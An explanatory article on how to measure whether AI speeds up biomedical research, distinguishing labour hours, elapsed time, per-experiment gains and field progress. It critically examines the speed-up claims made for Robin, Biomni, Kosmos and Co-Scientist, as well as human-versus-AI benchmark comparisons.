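# Can AI outpace human researchers in biomedical science, and how would the speed advantage be measured?

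## How biomedical research proceeds, and four meanings of "faster"

Biomedical researchers study living things, from single molecules to whole patients, to understand disease and find ways to prevent or treat it. AI systems now do parts of that work. They search the literature, suggest explanations, analyse data and, in a few laboratories, choose the next experiment for a robot to run. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Blekhman disputes this in the 2026 essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, arguing that slow experiments and slow institutions set the pace of research and that AI improves almost none of them.

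This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "faster", which people use for several different quantities. To tell these quantities apart, readers need some idea of how a research project runs.

### From a question to a treatment

Suppose a research group wants to know why scar tissue builds up in diseased livers, and whether blocking a particular protein would stop it. The group reads published research and forms a hypothesis, a claim specific enough for an experiment to prove it wrong. It then designs the experiment, choosing which cells to use, what dose to give, how many times to repeat the test and which untreated cells to compare with. It runs the experiment in a wet lab, where people or machines do physical experiments on molecules, cells, tissue or animals. The group usually tests cells in dishes first, then mice. It analyses the measurements, writes a paper and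 sends it to a journal, where other scientists review it before publication.

Much of the time in biomedical research is spent waiting. Blekhman estimates that grant money takes 12 to 18 months to arrive after the application, if it comes at all. Ethics approvals and breeding mice with the right genes each take many months, and revising a paper to satisfy reviewers can take years. These are round figures not based on a data set, but they give the order of magnitude.

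If the finding points towards a drug, the process is much longer. Corr and Williams (2009), in *The Pathway from Idea to Regulatory Approval*, describe it for small-molecule drugs, the ordinary kind that chemists synthesise. Researchers first establish that the target, the protein or gene the drug will act on, matters to the disease. They screen libraries of chemicals, some with more than 5 million compounds, and then test hundreds or thousands of variants of the promising ones. They then study safety in animals, and the company uses the results to ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug in people. Phase I trials look mainly for a safe dose, typically in 20 to 100 people. Phase II trials test for the first time whether the drug works, in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III trials try to prove the benefit in up to several thousand. The FDA then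 reviews the evidence, usually for 10 to 12 months. Corr and Williams estimate that the whole process takes 10 to 15 years, and attribute 75 per cent of research and development costs to failures.

Other sources break the timeline down by stage. AZoLifeSciences' *A Guide to Understanding the Drug Discovery Process* puts early research at three to six years and animal studies at about one. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, gives an average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval. A chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, divides the same total into 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for review. These estimates add up to between 14.5 and 17.5 years, a little more than the usual figure.

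How long research takes also depends heavily on the start and end dates one chooses. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, followed the blood-pressure drug amlodipine from its discovery to its adoption in British health policy and counted 23 years. Amlodipine reached Phase III trials after six years; during the other 17, researchers ran large trials and reviewed the evidence, and officials wrote guidance. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, started much earlier, at the point where publications about a drug's target begin to grow exponentially. For drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014, they found a median of 36 years from that point to approval, and a median of 8 years from the first human trial to approval. A claim that AI halves the time to a new drug therefore means little without a stated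 start and end point.

### What AI systems do at these stages

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as search, databases and code. Agents fit most easily into the desk work of reading, proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing data. Biomni, from Stanford University, is a general-purpose agent. Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, each divide the desk work among several specialised agents. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026, and both teams intend a scientist to stay involved at all times, according to the accompanying press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The underlying models (Gemini 2.0 for Co-Scientist, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 for Robin) were by then more than a year old, so published results of this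 kind come from older models than those a laboratory can use today.

In a lab-in-the-loop, an AI proposes experiments, people or robots run them, and the AI uses the results to propose the next ones. A self-driving laboratory is a lab-in-the-loop in which software chooses successive experiments and carries them out using robots.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden recently added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery, and used it to study brewer's yeast, according to the university's own account, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that software searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology for logical rules. The team combined those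 rules with chemical measurements to produce 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers picked hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test. A language model helped design the tests and turned them into machine instructions, and robots grew and sampled the yeast. One finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protected the cells from formic acid. People still did some of the physical work and set the bounds of the search. Machines also break, and Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on laboratories that run around the clock with students on hand to repair them.

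Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for AI, finds that AI agents are good at isolated subtasks but weak at carrying a whole analysis through. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 17 per cent of BixBench, a set of realistic data-analysis problems in biology, but that score is outdated because developers have replaced those models several times. The survey also finds that AI systems propose far more than anyone has tested, and that real experiments have confirmed results from only a handful of multi-agent systems. That finding should stay current for longer than the BixBench score. *Eye on AI*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), notes that Robin's makers admit it cannot yet write laboratory protocols precise enough to execute.

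### Four quantities

Labour hours per task are the hours people spend working on a task, regardless of how much calendar time passes. The speed-up is the labour hours needed without AI divided by those needed with it, for the same result at the same quality. If a researcher takes 40 hours to complete a literature review unaided and 4 hours to complete an equally good one with an agent, the speed-up is ten.

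Elapsed time per project is the calendar time from a project's start to its result, including waiting. A saving on this measure counts only if later work was waiting for the result. In the history of screening for aneurysms (dangerous swellings of the main artery), Hanney and colleagues found a study that ran from 1984 to 1991. Because the next trial had already begun in 1989, they attributed five years of delay to the study, although it lasted seven. If the study had finished in 1990, the next trial would not have started any sooner.

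Improvement per experiment is the gain from each test. It can be expressed as the hit rate, which is the share of tested candidates that show the effect sought. It can also be expressed as the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the AI method needs. If the reference method takes 60 tests to find a molecule that binds its target strongly and the AI method takes 20, the factor is three, however long each test takes. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that improvement per experiment matters so much in biology because tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a method that needs thousands of them is of little use. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a proposed solution at negligible cost, so a program can generate huge numbers of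 candidates and keep the best.

"Faster" can also describe the rate of progress of a whole field, such as the number of effective new treatments per year. This rate is research effort multiplied by research productivity, the progress a field makes per unit of effort. It is the quantity patients care about and the hardest to measure. Counting papers is a poor substitute. Stanford HAI counted about 29,000 AI-related publications in the life sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than the year before, but cautions that more papers do not necessarily mean better discoveries. Blekhman goes further and argues that AI makes it easier to produce papers but not knowledge.

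A hypothetical project shows how much these quantities can differ. The liver group described above needs 200 weeks from first reading to publication. An agent then does the reading and data analysis a hundred times faster, while the other steps take as long as before.

| Stage | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and hypothesis | 8 | about 0.1 |
| Funding and approvals | 60 | 60 |
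| Cell experiments | 30 | 30 |
| Mouse experiments | 60 | 60 |
| Data analysis | 4 | under 0.1 |
| Peer review and publication | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 200 | about 188 |

At 40 hours a week, the reading and analysis used to take one researcher 480 hours. They now take 4.8, a speed-up of 100 in labour hours. The speed-up in elapsed time is 200 weeks divided by 188, or about 1.06. A faster agent would hardly help, because the reading and analysis took only 12 of the original 200 weeks. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

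Suppose instead that the AI doesn't speed up the reading but chooses the cell experiments so well that 10 weeks of them yield as much as 30 would have. The acceleration factor for the experiments is only three, but the project shrinks from 200 weeks to 180, a speed-up of 1.11. This is more than the project gains when the AI does the reading a hundred times faster.

The saved hours are still useful because the researcher can spend them on something else. If the whole project takes 4,800 hours of work, saving 475 lets the same staff run about 11 per cent more projects, assuming they can get enough funding and mouse cages. The field would complete more projects, although each would take almost as long as before.

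### Being ahead and catching up

The claim that AI outpaces people may mean that AI performs better today (a lead in level) or that it is improving faster (a lead in rate). Either can be true without the other.

Straight lines are enough to show the relation. Let people start at level H₀ and gain h points a year, and let the AI start lower, at A₀, and gain a points a year. After t years people stand at H₀ + h·t and the AI at A₀ + a·t. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the crossing date:

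t = (H₀ − A₀) / (a − h)

The time the AI needs to catch up is today's gap in scores divided by the difference in yearly gains. Suppose people score 80 out of 100 for the quality of their experimental plans and gain 1 point a year, while the AI scores 50 and gains 7. The gap of 30 points shrinks by 6 points a year, so the AI catches up after five years, when both score 85. If the AI's yearly gain is no larger than people's, it never catches up.

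However, the date is sensitive to the AI's rate of improvement. If the AI's true gain were 4 points a year, the wait would double to ten years. At 2 points a year, the formula gives 30 years and an impossible score of 110 out of 100. Straight lines describe progress fairly well over short periods at best. For example, an AI that stops improving at 75 will never catch up with people who are already at 80.

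A single comparison cannot show when AI will match human experts, because it doesn't measure how fast either is improving. On PaperArena, where agents answer research questions by combining evidence from several papers, Stanford HAI reports that the best agent scored 38.8 per cent and experts with doctorates scored 83.5 per cent, a gap of almost 45 points for 2025 models.

The horizontal axis can also be the number of experiments done instead of calendar time. Suppose an AI starts a project with a score of 70 and learns nothing from its results, while human researchers start at 50 and gain 2 points per experiment. The researchers catch up after ten experiments and lead from then on.

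### AI alone, AI with people, people without AI

Each of these comparisons also requires specifying who is being compared. The human baseline, against which the AI is judged, is the measured or estimated performance of people working without AI. An AI working alone receives a goal and delivers a result without anyone steering or correcting it. Most laboratories use an arrangement between these two, in which people choose among the AI's proposals, check its work and run the experiments.

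The speed-up can differ a great deal between these arrangements. In the liver project, the AI alone needed 4.8 hours of someone's time. If a researcher spends another 43 hours checking its output, the total is about 48 hours and the speed-up drops from 100 to 10. A laboratory deciding whether to buy the system should use the lower figure unless the unchecked work is good enough to rely on.

It is also hard to tell how much credit for a discovery belongs to the AI. AACR recounts that Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. A panel of 30 experts assessed the proposals and selected the most promising. Three of the five drugs tested were active against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. That 60 per cent hit rate, from a very small sample, reflects the work of both the AI and the experts. To credit the AI alone, researchers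 would have to test the drugs it ranked highest, with no expert selection. To show that experts do better with AI than without it, they would have to compare these results with tests of drugs that similar experts had picked unaided.

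## Hours of human work saved on a task

Most of the very large speed-ups reported for AI in biomedicine refer to labour hours. Developers usually calculate them by dividing the time they estimate people would have needed for the same work by the AI's measured running time. They estimate the human time because few laboratories can spare an expert for months to repeat by hand what a program has already done.

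The AI's running time and the human hours it is compared with also measure different things. Running time is not labour, because nobody has to attend the program while it runs. It also leaves out the work people do to prepare the data, write the instructions and check the answer. The most quoted claims, those for Robin, Biomni and Kosmos, all have this problem to some degree.

### How Robin found a candidate drug

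Robin is a program that looks for existing drugs that might treat a disease they were not developed for. FutureHouse released a preprint (a paper not yet peer-reviewed) about it in May 2025, and *Nature* published the final version on 19 May 2026. The preprint, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes three AI agents that the program coordinates. Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses experimental data by writing and running code.

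The user names a disease. Robin writes general questions about it, Crow answers them from published papers, and Robin uses the answers to list ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. For each mechanism, Crow drafts a report on a laboratory test that would show whether a drug helps. A separate language model compares the reports in pairs, and Robin chooses the highest-ranked test. Much the same procedure then produces 30 candidate drugs. Falcon evaluates each drug in writing, and the judging model ranks the drugs, again by comparing them in pairs.

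The team tried this on dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Robin drew on 151 papers to choose a mechanism and about 400 more to choose drugs. It focused on the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that clears the retina's debris by engulfing it (phagocytosis). RPE cells do this less well with age, and the decline is greater in patients with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that would strengthen phagocytosis in these cells.

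In the first round, the researchers tested the five top-ranked candidates on cells in dishes. (The preprint names five, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, a FutureHouse blog post by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), gives the number as ten.) Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks the enzyme Rho kinase, performed best. It nearly doubled phagocytosis, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a summary of the published paper. Robin then recommended measuring how the compound changed gene activity, and Finch found a threefold rise in ABCA1, a gene whose product pumps fats out of cells.

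The researchers tested ten drugs in the second round. The most effective was ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Ghareeb (2026) reports in a short note, also titled *Robin*, that the *Nature* version adds tests in RPE cells derived from human tissue and a second candidate, KL001. This experimental compound acts on the cells' daily rhythm. The team did not give either drug to patients.

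People ran all of these experiments. They also replaced the test material Robin had suggested, fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, with fluorescent beads that were easier to get. A person did the first processing of the gene data, and specialists had to refine Finch's instructions before its analyses became reliable. Experts also compared pairs of hypotheses so the team could tune the judging model to their preferences. After tuning, an average of 7.25 of the model's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten.

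### Where the 872 hours come from

Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) quotes the *Nature* paper's central claim that Robin cut the "total cognitive labour" of one discovery cycle from an estimated 872–937 human hours to less than two. At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 22 to 23 weeks of one person's time. The comparison covers only thinking, not the hours people spent growing cells and running tests.

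Reading makes up more than half of the total. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), from an American technology-policy think tank, reports that Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, a task estimated to take people 540 hours. The number of papers matches the preprint's 151 plus roughly 400, and the estimate allows 59 minutes for each. Subtracting the reading from the totals leaves 332 to 397 hours, presumably for designing the tests, evaluating the drugs and analysing the data.

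| Part of the work | Estimated human hours | Robin's hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 551 papers | 540 | about 0.5 | about 1,080 |
| Everything else | 332–397 | under 1.5 | at least 221–265 |
| Whole cycle | 872–937 | under 2 | at least 436–468 |

Press reports have also put the speed-up at 200-fold, less than half of what the totals imply. This is close to the ratio for the work other than reading. The full totals would also give a 200-fold speed-up if Robin had needed about four and a half hours instead of two. Both figures can be right only if they refer to different parts of the work or to different running times.

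The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that a person would have read all 551 papers for about an hour each. Specialists already know part of the literature, discard most papers after reading the abstract, and stop when they have enough to make a decision. Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had suggested Y-27632 and found that the search had turned up a single paper showing that the compound helps sluggish RPE cells from human donors. A researcher who already knew that paper could have had the same idea in an afternoon.

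The assumption can also be wrong in the other direction, because most researchers would not have known the paper. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose mechanism scientists understood by 2010. It took another ten years and a large screening experiment to discover that the drug also protects hearing, although this effect follows directly from the known mechanism. In a case like that, people without AI would not have reached the result after 540 hours of reading, because nobody was looking for it. ITIF sees Robin's main advantage as connecting findings from fields that few people follow at once. A count of hours saved is a poor measure of that benefit.

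### An analysis that someone had to repeat

A speed-up also requires the AI to reach the same result at the same quality, and Robin's record on this is mixed. In the preprint, Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. In the *Nature* version, Finch's figure is 1.89-fold, close to the human scientist's.

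The data came from flow cytometry, in which cells pass one at a time through a laser beam and a detector records how brightly each one glows. The more fluorescent beads a cell has engulfed, the brighter it is. Before calculating an average, the analyst must exclude debris, clumps and dead cells, and deciding where to set the cutoffs is partly a matter of judgement. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that human analysts set them differently and that Finch's results vary between runs on identical data, so Robin can launch ten analyses and combine them. The human analyst also subtracted background glow, but there was too little of it to explain a fourfold gap.

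Both analyses identified ripasudil as effective, so the error didn't change which drug the team put forward, but it did affect how promising the drug looked. A company deciding whether to pay for animal studies would treat a 1.75-fold effect (a 75 per cent increase) quite differently from a 7.5-fold effect (a 650 per cent increase).

The discrepancy emerged because a person reanalysed the data without the AI, so the team did not save those hours. If a laboratory has to do this every time, Finch provides a second opinion but saves no labour on the analysis. ITIF reports that Finch scored 47.9 per cent on a set of biostatistics tasks and 15.3 per cent on bioinformatics tasks, which need more steps of reasoning. A current model would probably do better, but a laboratory would still have to measure how much better before it could stop repeating the work.

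### Biomni's 40 minutes

*Science* published a paper in July 2026 on Biomni, a general-purpose agent from Stanford. Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* describes how a user uploaded more than 450 files of glucose readings, food records and physical activity data, and asked Biomni to find interesting and plausible hypotheses. In 40 minutes it cleaned and combined the files, drew charts and identified patterns linking food intake to body temperature. Jure Leskovec, senior author of the *Science* paper, estimates that a person would have needed 60 hours or more, which is at least 90 times as long.

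Sixty hours for 450 files is eight minutes per file, which is believable for someone opening and tidying them one by one. A competent programmer might finish much sooner by writing a script to process all files of the same type together. The question was also open-ended. A person asked to "find interesting hypotheses" in the data could stop after a day or continue for a year, so there is no definite amount of human work to compare with. Leskovec also leads the project, so he has an interest in the answer. His estimate may still be right, but it is one person's guess about one task that no human did for comparison.

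Benchmark questions have known answers, so comparing Biomni with experts on them can show whether it is right about as often as a specialist. Any fair claim of speed requires comparable accuracy, but accuracy on short questions doesn't show how many hours the agent saves on a real data set, where part of the work is deciding what to ask.

Leskovec argues that laborious mechanical work holds biomedical researchers back, not a lack of intelligence or ideas. If he is right, tidying data is a good task to hand over, partly because mistakes in it are fairly easy to spot. Biomni also records its steps and cites its sources, which should shorten the checking. But five hours of checking would still cut the speed-up from 90 times to 12 times, even if Leskovec's figure of 60 hours were exactly right.

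### Kosmos and the six months

Edison Scientific, the company that built Kosmos, went further than either of the other teams in trying to justify its human baseline. Its staff include several of Robin's authors. A scientist gives Kosmos a data set and a research objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it launches up to ten literature searches and data analyses in parallel, records the results in a shared summary (the "world model"), and uses that summary to plan the next cycle. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. It then produces three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

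In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the equivalent human time in two ways. In one, they count tasks, allowing 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers (375 hours) and two hours for each of 166 data analyses (332 hours). The total is 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month.

The Kosmos estimate is based on 15 minutes of reading per paper, a quarter of the time allowed for Robin, although the two teams overlap. At an hour per paper, a Kosmos run would be equal to 10.5 months of work instead of 4.1. At 15 minutes per paper, Robin's 872–937 hours would fall to about 470–535. An hour is reasonable for a paper that a scientist studies closely, and 15 minutes for one they skim. But the Kosmos estimate is only a rough guide, since it more than doubles when this one assumption changes.

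The other estimate is the source of the widely quoted "six months". The team asked seven academic groups how long they would have needed to produce the findings of a 20-cycle run, and the average answer was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months. The groups had supplied data or tested the system, and their members are among the paper's authors, so they were well informed but had a stake in the result.

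The wording of the question also matters, because it asked for elapsed time. The groups had to imagine that their laboratory received the data on 1 January and state in calendar time when it would have had comparable findings without AI. The questionnaire asked separately how many full-time employees would have worked on the project, and labour is the elapsed time multiplied by that number. Six calendar months would be three months of work if a doctoral student had spent half of each week on the project, or twelve if two people had worked on it full time. Mitchener and colleagues describe the result as six months of the collaborators' own research time, which is accurate only if the equivalent of one full-time person had worked on it throughout.

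The questionnaire also asked the groups how long it had taken them in the past to reach a similar claim after collecting the data. An estimate based on past work is a better baseline than one for an imagined project, though memory is fallible and scientists rarely record their hours.

### Checking what Kosmos wrote

To check the reports' accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three of them and asked expert scientists to verify each one. The experts did not see the code or citations behind the statements, and had to do their own analysis for claims based on data and find their own support for claims from the literature.

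| Type of statement | Share the experts supported |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining several results | 57.9% |
| All 102 statements | 79.4% |

Interpretations did worst, and they are what readers most want from a research report. The percentages are consistent with experts supporting 11 of only 19 such statements, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also note that evaluators found its claims too strong.

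Some of the errors are hard to detect without going back to the data. In one case, Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice. The expert who redid the analysis found that the program had mixed up the values for some of the animals, and that the real correlation was weak and not significant.

A typical Kosmos run produces three or four narratives with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims. At the measured error rate, 15 to 20 of them would be wrong, and the user would not know which. If each claim took half an hour to check, checking them all would take a scientist about 40 to 50 hours, roughly four times as long as the run itself. In practice a user would check only the claims that matter to the next decision, which takes less time but leaves some errors uncorrected.

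The work people do before a run is also easy to overlook. Kosmos did best on clearly labelled and properly normalised data, which people had to prepare. For several of the published discoveries, earlier runs had gone in other directions, depending on how the researchers had processed the data. The instructions for a study of solar cells include a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated a key quantity, so someone must have found the error in an earlier run and written the instructions to prevent it. Repeated runs on the same data also don't always lead to the same discoveries.

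Kosmos can nevertheless do substantial work. In one test it received unpublished measurements from the brains of cooled mice and identified the same main chemical change as the scientists who had collected them. It also proposed an explanation, which the original researchers had not considered, for why certain neurons are vulnerable in old age. The pattern it described appeared again in an independent mouse data set, and four of five repeat analyses in human data supported it. Edison's data-analysis agent did most of the work in the repeat analyses.

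### Do longer runs produce proportionally more?

Mitchener and colleagues also report that the number of valuable findings grew linearly with the number of cycles, up to the 20 they tested. If that held beyond 20 cycles, a laboratory could get more such findings by paying for more computing.

The evidence comes from the same groups, who assessed the findings after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. Three points are few for establishing a straight line, and the groups' estimates of equivalent human time only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled.

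The two results are compatible if a human team would need a large, fixed amount of time at the start. If the team needed about two months to learn the data and the literature, plus a fifth of a month for each cycle's findings, the work would take three months by cycle 5 and six by cycle 20. Later findings would then be as valuable as early ones but would have taken people less time. It is also possible that the later findings were easier or more superficial, which a simple count would not show.

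One of the published studies suggests that running Kosmos for longer does not always produce a better report. In a project on Alzheimer's disease, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles and judged the report after cycle 8 more coherent than the final one. They then wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier report and had Kosmos produce a final version from those and the full set of analyses. This was a single case, but it shows that extra cycles can produce more findings and also more work in selecting among them.

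### The net saving

A laboratory deciding whether to use such a system needs to know how many hours it would save after all the human work on the AI's side. For one usable result, the net saving is

S = H − (i + c)/p − r

Here H is the number of hours people would have spent to get the same result without AI. Each run of the AI costs i hours of instruction, including preparing the data, and c hours of checking. The share of runs that turn out usable is p, and r is the time it takes to repair the flaws in a usable one. Dividing by p accounts for failed runs. If only one run in four is usable, the laboratory will on average pay for instructing and checking four of them. The speed-up in labour hours follows from the same quantities:

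speed-up = H / ((i + c)/p + r)

Neither formula includes the AI's running time, because nobody works during it. Running time affects elapsed time and the computing bill.

Suppose a laboratory uses a system like Robin for one discovery cycle, and that the cycle would take 872 hours of human work without AI (H), the lower published estimate. The other values here are invented for illustration. Each run takes 20 hours to instruct and 60 hours to check, half of the runs are usable, and repairing a usable run takes 30 hours. The human work with AI is then (20 + 60) / 0.5 + 30 = 190 hours. The laboratory saves 872 − 190 = 682 hours, and the speed-up is 872 / 190, or about 4.6.

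A specialist might have read only 50 papers instead of 551. At the same 59 minutes per paper, the reading would take 49 hours instead of 540, and H would fall from 872 to 381. The work of instructing, checking and repairing would stay the same.

| | Person reads 551 papers | Person reads 50 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours without AI | 872 | 381 |
| Human hours with AI | 190 | 190 |
| Net saving in hours | 682 | 191 |
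| Speed-up in labour hours | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Human hours divided by two hours of running time | 436 | about 190 |

Changing a single assumption about how people read cuts the saving by almost three-quarters. A laboratory would still gain from a speed-up of two, but this is far below 436 and depends on the system working fairly often. To break even, the laboratory needs 9.5 per cent of runs to be usable with 551 papers, or about 23 per cent with 50.

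The formula assumes that the checker recognises a failed run. If nobody had repeated Finch's first analysis, the 7.5-fold effect would have counted as a success, with no time lost at that stage. Other researchers would have lost time later by planning experiments around an effect that was much smaller than they believed. Less checking therefore makes the measured speed-up look better while shifting some of the lost time to other people.

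The laboratory in the example would still spend 190 hours on the task if the system needed one hour instead of two. More reliable models and output that is easier to check would reduce the human work. If nine runs in ten were usable, it would fall from 190 hours to 119. If each run also took 20 hours to check instead of 60, it would fall to 74, and even the specialist who reads only 50 papers would be about five times faster with AI. Laboratories could measure these quantities by having staff log their time. Researchers at Google and MIT have already surveyed scientists about how long checking takes.

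## Head-to-head comparisons of AI and human researchers

If people and an AI system both attempt a task, researchers can measure how long people take instead of guessing. Few biomedical teams have run such comparisons, and some of the best-known evaluations mainly compare AI systems with each other.

### What a fair comparison needs

The AI and the human researchers have to answer the same question with the same information. If one side has patient records or a paper that the other lacks, the result partly measures that advantage. Their resources should also be comparable, but hours of human work are hard to compare with computing power. A study can at least report both, along with the hours people spent instructing the AI.

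The judges shouldn't know whether an AI or a human produced each answer, since some scientists distrust machines and others are easily impressed by them. Whoever runs the comparison should also fix the endpoint, the measure that decides the outcome, before seeing any results. If they instead choose among 20 independent measures afterwards, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, even when the two sides are equally good.

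A comparison also has to count every attempt. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance per run of proposing a drug that works. A team that runs it ten times and reports only the best run has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having a success to report. Running the AI ten times is sensible, but its budget should include all ten runs and the laboratory work needed to find out which was best.

### Quality against time

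The outcome can also depend on how long each side has. For an answer of quality q, the speed-up is

speed-up(q) = time people need to reach q / time the AI needs to reach q

This ratio can be large for a mediocre answer and below 1 for an excellent answer. If the AI never reaches q, there is no speed-up to report. Plotting quality against time for the AI and the human researchers shows how the ratio changes with q.

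The best-known comparison comes from AI engineering. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, set seven tasks, such as making a program run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview attempted the same tasks. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting program, and 1 meant matching a good solution that the designers had prepared.

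With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours split across several attempts, and only the best attempt counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents led early because they tried out solutions more than ten times as fast, but the experts made better use of extra time.

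Those models are long out of date. METR has since used these and many other tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. People have therefore probably lost the lead they had at eight hours on well-defined engineering tasks. Open-ended research seems harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave newer agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

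### Eight language models and the DREAM contests

The DREAM challenges are open contests in biomedical data analysis. The organisers publish a question and some training data, teams around the world build prediction models, and the organisers score the models on test data the teams have not seen. The results provide a human baseline that is measured rather than estimated.

In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models four tasks from three past challenges. They asked each model for one program in R and one in Python, and ran the programs without correcting their mistakes. Four models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0) produced at least one program that worked. Those four models' R programs completed 14 of 16 tasks, and their Python programs completed 7.

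| Task | Measure | Median human team | Best human team | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy, from gene activity in blood | Error in weeks | 5.4 | 4.5 | 5.42 |
| Age of the placenta, from chemical marks on DNA | Error in weeks | 2.5 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| Preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Early preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

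AUROC is the probability that a prediction model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman who gave birth early than to one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. On both preterm tasks, the median team and the AI that matched it were barely better than guessing. The winning teams were significantly better than the AI at estimating the stage of pregnancy and at predicting early preterm birth. On the placenta task, programs from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both beat the winning team, and the difference was significant for the best AI result (p = 0.02).

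The placenta task was also the fairest of the four. Neither side had feedback from the test data, whereas on the other three tasks the human teams did, and they could usually submit the best of three to five attempts. For the preterm tasks, the human teams could also use several samples per woman and additional measurements, while the language models received a simplified data set. On the placenta task, the winning human team used clinical details that the AI did not have, but it built a complicated multi-stage model. GPT-4o chose ridge regression, a standard method that works well with hundreds of thousands of variables and only about 2,000 samples.

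The AI column has an advantage of its own, because it shows the best of up to 16 programs per task, chosen by score on the test data. A laboratory using a single model could not make that selection. When Sarwal and colleagues gave o3-mini-high the same prompts three more times, it again completed 87.5 per cent of the tasks, but its accuracy varied with the method it used in each run.

The models took between a few seconds and two minutes to write their programs, while the contests had allowed three months. The ratio of at least 65,000 is a poor measure of the AI's speed advantage, because three months was the period for submitting entries and nobody recorded how many hours the teams worked. People had also done some of the work for the AI beforehand by specifying the data, the split between training and test sets, and the measure of success.

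### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist produces hypotheses, which are harder to score because there is usually no answer to check them against. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system ranks them in a tournament instead. One agent generates hypotheses and another reviews them against the literature. A ranking agent then compares them in pairs, simulating a scientific debate between the leading ones before picking a winner. Another agent refines the best hypotheses, which then compete again.

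The results feed into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points with every match. In the usual version of the system, a hypothesis rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 200 points means winning about three matches in four. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, and ratings were still rising when the runs ended.

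Seven biomedical experts also wrote their best guesses for 15 difficult goals, and these were entered in the tournament. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually overtook the experts' guesses. However, the judge was a language model applying the same criteria that Co-Scientist had used to improve its hypotheses. The experts had also supplied only a first guess, while the system's entries had been criticized and revised many times.

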